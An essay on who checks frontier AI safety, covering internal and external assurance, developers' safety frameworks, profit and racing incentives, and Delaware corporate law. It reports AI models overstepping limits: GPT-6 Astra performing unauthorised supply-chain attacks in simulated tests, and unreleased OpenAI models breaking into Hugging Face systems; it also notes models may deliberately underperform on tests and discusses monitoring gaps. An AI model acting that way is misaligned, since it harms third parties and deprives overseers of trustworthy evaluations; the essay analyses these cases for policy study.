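# Company profit, shareholder pressure and regulators' incentives in AI safety oversight

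## Who checks that advanced AI is safe?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are called frontier AI developers. Before a developer releases a new model, someone has to judge whether the model could, for example, help a criminal break into a power grid or help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer's own staff make that judgment first, and the developer earns money when they conclude that the model is safe enough to sell. Private testing organisations, government scientists and officials with legal powers may also examine the model. How much these outsiders see varies a great deal, and so does whether anyone has to act on what they find.

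This checking is called assurance. It means using evidence to find out whether a safety claim is true, and reporting the result to those who rely on it. Internal assurance is done by the company's employees, and external assurance by public officials or private bodies outside it. A hybrid arrangement divides the checking between the two and has rules for how each uses the other's work. A company that invites a few outside testers only when it chooses to has some external assurance, but it lacks the rules that a hybrid arrangement requires.

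Two claims about who should check AI safety need testing. The first is that a regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on companies, need not weigh profit or shareholder demands. Taken literally, this is nearly true by definition, since a public agency has no profits or shareholders. But officials face political and budgetary pressures of their own, so it is an open question whether freedom from profit and shareholder pressure leads them to make better safety decisions. The second claim is that internal and external checks work better together than either does alone.

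### One release decision

Every large developer now starts from a published safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, explained in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. Developers write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic now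 presents its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot unconditionally commit to meeting alone.

The public could see part of how OpenAI decided whether to release its model GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that the company was pausing some internal work on Astra to add stricter safeguards, because the model had proved significantly better at cybersecurity tasks. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

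Findings of this kind come from the company's own tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes two steps. Internal teams first measure whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither step has a clear pass mark. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company keeps to meet Californian and European law, treats the tests as only proxies for the real danger. Some of them can help rule a danger out, but a high score does not prove that the danger exists. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. The final decision rests on what the company calls "a holistic judgment", so it matters a good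 deal who makes it.

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from across the company. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Outsiders can find it hard to confirm even that the staff behind such work exist. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

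Anthropic's process looks similar up to this point. Its experts draft a risk report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

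Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee's power to act on a briefing that raised safety concerns is disputed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, which would include halting a release.

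Outsiders were also involved in the Astra decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 3 September, includes sections on tests by the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Before the public had access to Astra, the institute tested a version with its cyber safeguards switched off. On 28 September, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra, asked only to complete a cybersecurity test, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The terms of release had been public for almost four weeks by then, since Fried (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, that a broad release was coming, with the full cyber abilities open only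 to a limited group of testers.

Neither company's framework requires outside review for every release. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts. Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that can automate much of AI research and the public version omits important information, though the trust can also request one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, normally after executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

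Regulators are entitled to safety documentation whether or not the company wants to provide it. OpenAI's governance framework addresses Californian and European rules, under which the company documents its risk assessment in a model report and notifies the authorities of certain serious incidents.

### Three lines inside the company

Large companies in other industries have long organised their internal checks using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The model groups staff by their distance from the product. Operating staff build and sell it and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff help them manage those risks, but also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, a team separate from both, checks whether the controls work. Operating staff and risk staff both belong to management, so a risk officer who objects to a launch may answer to the same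 executive who wants it. Internal auditors report to the board, so they can bypass that executive.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how an AI company might apply the three lines model. Leaders of individual research projects or products would have first responsibility for risk, under the executives in charge of research and technology. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns an AI provider's departments to the three lines in much the same way, and adds that the audit committee should check whether the lines work, with an outside auditor if necessary.

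The model is popular, but nobody really knows whether it works. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is research on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett still thinks it plausible that the model can work, depending mostly on how a company implements it.

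Its critics, whose complaints Schuett collects, say that companies have tended to reward operating staff for profit over caution. They say risk staff are close enough to operating staff to absorb the same attitudes, and often lack the expertise to challenge them. Risk staff may also fail to notice that they see only what operating staff choose to show them. And when there are several layers of checkers, everybody may assume that somebody else has looked.

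In 2022 Schuett saw no sign that AI developers had adopted the three lines of defense model, although the big technology companies did have internal audit teams. Developers' current safety frameworks roughly fit it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does the reviewing and challenging that the model assigns to risk staff. In Anthropic's policy, the nearest counterpart to internal audit is a regular internal review of how the company carries out the policy, plus a roughly annual review by an outside party. That party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

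Some writers on banking have proposed a fourth line of public supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal auditors. That would be a hybrid arrangement in the sense above, and it depends on what kind of outsider is involved.

### Regulators, auditors and evaluators

An auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. An evaluator is an outside body that tests models or assesses their risks, with or without a formal standard. People often blur the distinction by calling any outside test an audit.

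| | Who pays? | What may they see? | What can they compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through compulsory fees | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Disclosure, changes, penalties or a halt, as far as its legal powers reach |
| Auditor | Usually the company under audit | Internal records, systems and staff, under a contract or a law | Nothing directly, but it can refuse a clean report |
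| Evaluator | The company, donors or a government | Often only the model's answers to questions; sometimes much more | Nothing; it can publish if its terms of access allow |

A publicly funded body can be an evaluator rather than a regulator. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within a government department. The institute tests models and publishes the results, so by these definitions it is an evaluator, and its unwelcome findings about Astra did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. Evaluators can also differ widely in their access. Some send questions to a model over the internet, while embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to that of employees.

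An auditor's influence comes from customers, insurers or lawmakers who refuse to deal with a company that lacks a clean report, and it depends on a standard that everyone accepts. Little of this exists yet for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say they would like to see audits in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They also observe that standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to form, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on such information. Evaluators therefore do most of the outside checking of AI.

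An evaluator's work for a company also differs from job to job. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions. Outsiders may confirm the company's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They may probe the model with their own methods. Or they may contribute expertise the company lacks, for instance in biology, and design tests for its internal teams to use. The third is useful but barely counts as an external check, because the outsider is acting as extra staff. When a safety document names an evaluator, it is worth finding out which of the three took place.

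### What the company knows and outsiders do not

The company has the training records, the earlier versions of the model, the versions without safeguards, and the logs of what happened when its own employees used them. It also knows which tests it ran and did not publish. Most outside evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, have black-box access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read the answers but cannot look inside it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that to check even a single published test result, an outsider may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact wording of every question and the scoring rules, since small changes in wording can shift the result.

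Brundage and colleagues expect private information to become more important, for several reasons. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer them only to selected customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber tools. It may hold back details that criminals could exploit, often rightly. As systems grow more complicated, their final answers reveal less about how they reached them. A capable model may also deliberately do badly on a test.

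One framework has four levels of audit, ranked by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. For now, every outside assessment of a frontier model therefore relies partly on what the company says.

This strongly supports keeping insiders in the process but only weakly supports leaving it to them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that self-assessment benefits from access to the relevant material and was, at the time, the more mature practice, but that companies grading themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders would be. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can happen, with safety teams coming under pressure to narrow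 their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on schedule.

The company also has gaps in its knowledge. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government knows things about that risk that the developer does not. Outsiders who work with several companies can compare them, which no single company can do. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them.

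Internal and external checks can probably each supply something the other lacks. Brundage and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum and the American agency all conclude that the two complement each other. Their agreement is limited evidence, however, because *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that carry out external assessments, and the Forum speaks for the companies that would undergo them and recommends them only "where appropriate". They also disagree, mostly by implication, about who decides when outside assessors are brought in. The cases of problems found and fixed do not compare a combined system with a good internal or external one on its own.

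Combining them could even do some harm. NTIA accepts that pressing companies to open themselves to outside scrutiny may make their self-examination less rigorous. The software industry's trade group had told the agency that companies required to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. The worry is reasonable, although the group has an obvious interest in raising it. An employee who knows that a regulator or a journalist will read a memo may write it more carefully or not write it at all.

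## How does the need for profit affect a company's safety decisions?

A company that delays a release for more testing pays for the delay, but if the testing prevents a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so doesn't appear in the decision-maker's accounts. Even managers who care about strangers may give too little weight to harms missing from those accounts, especially when investors and rivals are pressing them to move faster.

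In an invented example, delaying a model for more testing would cost $2 billion, whether counted for the company alone or for society as a whole. A disaster would do $500 billion of damage, of which the company could pay at most $50 billion before it ran out of money. Society gains from the delay if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points (2 ÷ 500), but the company gains only if it cuts the chance by more than 4 points (2 ÷ 50). If the delay cuts the chance by 1 point, it saves society $5 billion on average but saves the company only $0.5 billion, so a company that looked only at its own accounts would release the model without the extra testing.

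Damage of $500 billion is an extreme case, but developers plan for harm on that scale. OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic loss runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet and cause damage of about that size.

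The weakest assumption is that a delay costs the company and society the same amount. If customers switch to a rival in the meantime, the company loses sales but society loses very little, so the company has even more reason to hurry. But users often get more value from a product than they pay for it. If the delay cost society $10 billion in lost benefits, it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than 2 points, and the company's threshold of 4 would look less unreasonable.

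### Harm beyond what a company can pay

The $50 billion ceiling in the example comes from what law and economics scholars call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a party can cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

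In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *ℓ* the harm it would do and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. Under strict liability, where injurers must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, an injurer who is neutral about risk minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. When *y* is smaller than *ℓ*, the injurer takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough, it takes none. The injurer may also take up activities it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage.

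A negligence rule works better than strict liability in one respect. An injurer pays only if it took less than proper care, so taking proper care removes its liability completely. Suppose the chance of disaster in the delay example is 5% without the extra testing and 4% with it. Under strict liability, the delay saves the company $0.5 billion on average, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases on time. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat the delay as proper care, waiting saves the company its whole expected liability of $2.5 billion, so it waits.

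But the court has to know what proper care is, and standards for frontier AI are only beginning to form. A company that has taken proper care also pays nothing for the remaining 4% risk, which costs society $20 billion on average, so the rule gives it no financial reason to consider whether to build the model at all. Under either rule, victims have to show who harmed them. If the company in the original example expects victims to trace only half of the disasters it causes back to it, its threshold for delaying doubles to 8 points.

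Insurance alone won't fix this, because the company has little reason to buy full cover. Nine tenths of the premium would go towards losses that it could never have paid anyway. Lawmakers can make cover compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their level of care.

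This theory predicts that, all else equal, a rich company will be more careful than a start-up. It also implies that companies have a reason to limit the assets that victims could claim, for instance by putting the risky business in a subsidiary or by borrowing against assets so that lenders can claim them first.

### Racing between rivals

Companies could cut corners even if they bore the full cost of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

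Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The paper calls *e* enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

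Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*.

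With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams can see each other's capabilities. For two teams at maximum enmity, this raises the chance of disaster from a half to two thirds, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The result slightly complicates the case for more openness among developers, although it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not their safety measures.

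In this model, a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it. The team's liability is unlimited and it can't shift any of the harm onto others, yet teams still skimp on safety. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to stop a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared projects and trust, merging teams, or agreeing to leave the equilibrium together.

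I wouldn't take the percentages literally. The model has one prize and one winner, whereas AI companies release models repeatedly and share a market, so a company may survive falling behind for a few months. Enmity may also have causes other than profit. Amodei argues that if careful companies didn't build advanced AI, authoritarian powers might end up controlling it, and someone who believes that has a reason to race even without shareholders.

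In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. In the same post, they argue that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org.

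### Investors, staff and managers

A company with large profits from other products can absorb a $2 billion delay fairly easily. A company that buys its computing power with investors' money has to keep showing them progress. A delay just before a funding round could lower its valuation or cause the round to fail, and so cost it much more than the lost sales. Investors can lose only what they put in, but their possible gains have no such limit, so a risky launch looks better to them than to the public. This is an inference from how these companies raise money. Direct evidence that a funding round changed a safety decision would be hard to get because the relevant conversations are private.

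Safety work and paying customers can compete for the same computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The following month, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui attributes the shortage to heavy use of the new Astra model, not to monitoring, but when capacity is this tight, computing power used for safety checks leaves less for customers.

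Employees who are paid in shares face these pressures personally. Someone with $5 million in company shares gains if a launch goes well and can lose no more than $5 million if it goes catastrophically badly. Companies normally pay staff in shares to align their interests with those of the owners, but this does nothing to align them with the interests of outsiders.

Managers can also benefit from taking risks if they leave before a disaster happens. A manager who accepts a 1% chance of disaster every year for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving with no disaster, a good record and valuable shares. A more cautious colleague would have delayed products and probably couldn't point to a disaster they had prevented. Directors may also have legal duties to shareholders, depending on the company's legal form.

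### How developers' safety frameworks score

If profit weakens safety decisions, signs of it may appear in the rules that developers write for themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised in 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

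A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring of the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows seven of the companies and three criteria that are relevant to whether anyone inside a company can resist commercial pressure.

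| Developer | Overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for a risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for a risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the risk decisions or challenges them.

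These scores are based on published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. OpenAI earned its 90% because its framework gives the board the power to reverse management's decisions, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain disputes how much power the board's safety committee has in practice. The scores also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

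It's also hard to know how much of this to blame on profit. AI risk management is young, so low scores against a standard borrowed from nuclear power are not surprising. That explanation is weakest for governance, because other industries have long had boards, risk officers and auditors. A company that copied the best governance provision found among the twelve would score 75% in that area, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt practices that already exist, but they don't show that commercial motives are the reason.

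The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that needing investors' money weakens governance. Google DeepMind and Meta have very profitable parent businesses and so less need to please new investors, but they scored only 12% and 15% on governance, while Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. Either the need to raise capital matters less than expected, or something else, perhaps the companies' founding aims, outweighs it.

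### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Commercial pressure is easier to see in clauses that tie a company's safeguards to its competitors' actions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced one in April 2025, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", though it is unclear what they would be more protective than. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*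 (2026) had reported that a rewrite was under way.

Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions in other companies' policies. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor had an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, reasoning that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a rival's earlier release could exempt a Meta model.

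In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. It gave a long public explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes at other companies.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the danger remains and the careful developer loses influence over the industry. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage.

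This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Each of five companies can truthfully claim that its model adds little to the danger created by the other four, and no company is responsible for the total. Once one lowers its safeguards, the baseline for the others drops too. This closely resembles the ratchet in the race model, except that here the companies have written it down in advance. OpenAI's conditions should slow the process, since they require a public announcement and a check on overall risk, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

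### Shortened tests and an expensive pause

There is little public evidence that companies have cut testing short. In April 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. That same month, OpenAI said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower reviews by experts. Automation can make a review both faster and better, so a shorter review is not necessarily weaker. But OpenAI chose the faster release schedule, and its testing had to fit around it.

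In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish safety results, even though it had committed to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded limits xAI had set in a draft framework. The final framework, published in August, left those limits out. The sequence looks bad, but it doesn't establish why xAI removed them.

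In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) make the broader claim that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that competition leaves less time to find failures. The claim is plausible and fits what Brundage and colleagues describe, but Williams and Scurrell give no measurements to support it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During an internal test, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources into safety. OpenAI said the security work had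 caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

So a developer under heavy competition did accept a large cost for safety, but it did so after the harm had happened, when the victim was a known company and everyone knew whose models were responsible. By then, OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to act. Before the incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some runs in which models could use tools. Wider monitoring would have taken more computing power, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that cost was the reason for the gap.

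### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei believes that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. He says Anthropic's strategy has been to demonstrate this so that developers start to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

The need for profit can give a company reason to prevent several kinds of harm. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files and payments will pay more for one that doesn't leak or delete them. Researchers who worry about AI may refuse to work for a reckless employer, and few people can do these jobs. Siddiqui lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that preceded OpenAI's more cautious stance in September 2026. Liability also encourages caution, since even a bill capped at $50 billion is worth avoiding.

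Owners also stand to lose future business, which the delay example left out. Suppose a disaster would wipe out $150 billion in future profits on top of the $50 billion in damages. With $200 billion at stake, the company gains from the delay if testing cuts the risk by more than 1 percentage point, whereas the threshold was 4 points before. Society's threshold is still 0.4 points, but most of the gap between the two has closed without any regulator.

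Developers have also copied one another to some extent. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time of the SaferAI scoring. But those twelve had pledged at a 2024 government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, so competition can't be the only reason they did. Six other companies that made the pledge had not kept it. If safety were a strong selling point, companies would also be expected to copy each other's best provisions. A framework that combined all of those provisions would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most companies have not done this.

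Companies have the least to gain from safety measures that protect people who aren't their customers. A buyer notices when a model deletes its data, but not when the same model gives a stranger slightly too much help with a pathogen. The buyer may even dislike the safeguards against such help, because they sometimes block legitimate work. Customers might still pay for these safeguards out of conscience or fear of scandal, but I expect those motives to be much weaker than the desire to protect their own files.

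When disasters are rare, it is harder to tell a careful developer from a careless one by reputation, because reputation depends on a track record. If one developer's models carry a 1% chance of disaster each year and another's carry 2%, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years and the second about 82%. The second is twice as dangerous, but most of the time customers, recruits and investors would see no difference. They would have to judge by the developers' own accounts of their precautions, which can be reassuring even when the company is careless.

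Damage to one company's reputation can also spread to its rivals. Amodei argues that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, partly because milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the public reacts to a disaster by turning against all AI companies, the careful ones lose business too, and the careless one bears only part of the damage. Caution is then less profitable than the delay example suggests.

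Amodei himself now thinks competing on safety is not enough. He wants developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has committed on its own to the first step, taking in embedded evaluators. That should help with the track-record problem, since outsiders could check precautions without waiting for a disaster. Common limits on the pace of progress would require companies to agree and, in some cases, governments to help with legal obstacles. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, but notes that agreement may be hard to reach.

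Both companies would benefit commercially from a slowdown that applied to everyone, since they could slow down without falling behind. Amodei openly presents this as an advantage of the plan, saying developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

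## Can a company's legal structure protect safety from shareholder pressure?

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law largely determines what their directors owe to shareholders. Directors have fiduciary duties, which are duties to act for the benefit of someone whose property they manage. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, without using their position to enrich themselves.

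The law still doesn't require directors to choose the most profitable option every time. When shareholders challenge an ordinary business decision, Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut it, for instance by proving that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome, the court won't consider whether the decision was a good one.

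In the earlier example of a model whose extra testing costs $2 billion, the directors of an ordinary company could approve the delay because a disaster might destroy the company's future business. A court wouldn't review how they weighed the costs and benefits, and they wouldn't be liable even if the delay turned out to waste money.

The business judgment rule also protects directors who read a worrying safety report, discuss it and release the model anyway. They must still make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, a requirement lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. But a board can meet that duty by having a working system for hearing about risks, whatever it then decides to do about them.

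### What craigslist's founders got wrong

Directors get into legal trouble when they openly refuse to pursue profit at all. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2010), eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified advertising site craigslist, sued Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled the company and had little interest in making money from it. To protect the site's culture, they had adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares.

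The court struck the plan down, ruling that directors cannot use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in *The eBay Decision*, a 2010 summary by the law firm Skadden). The judge, William Chandler, reasoned that the founders had chosen to run a for-profit company and had to accept the duties that came with it.

The founders had also staggered the board's elections, which made it harder for eBay to win a seat. The court reviewed this change under the business judgment rule and upheld it, according to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The ruling was therefore narrower than many commentators thought. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (Boatright, 2017) reports that they took it as decisive proof that maximising shareholders' wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company.

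An article in the *American University Business Law Review* (volume 2, issue 1) compares the case with *Dodge v. Ford*, which Henry Ford lost in Michigan in 1919. In both cases, strong-willed defendants told the court that they were putting other people ahead of shareholders, and did not seriously try to connect their decisions to shareholders' long-term benefit. An AI company's directors could easily make that connection, since a disaster would be bad for business.

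The threat of being sued for too much caution therefore puts little pressure on a company. Shareholders can apply more pressure by voting directors out, selling their shares or declining to provide new money.

The law is stricter when directors sell control of a company, because they normally have to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. By the same reasoning, the directors of an ordinary AI company might have to sell it to a careless buyer.

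### The duty to balance

*Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* by Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) explains that Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation, since 2013. This is still a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business.

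In the delay example, the extra testing could save society $5 billion on average. Directors of an ordinary company can count only the part of this that eventually benefits the company, while directors of a public benefit corporation can count all of it and say so in the minutes without worrying about *eBay v. Newmark*.

But the statute doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest, and it makes their choice hard to challenge. Under the test described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026), directors have done their duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied the risks and released a model early to beat a rival would probably pass, as would a board that waited. Under the same statute, owning shares in the company doesn't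 by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance these interests, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can still count as disinterested.

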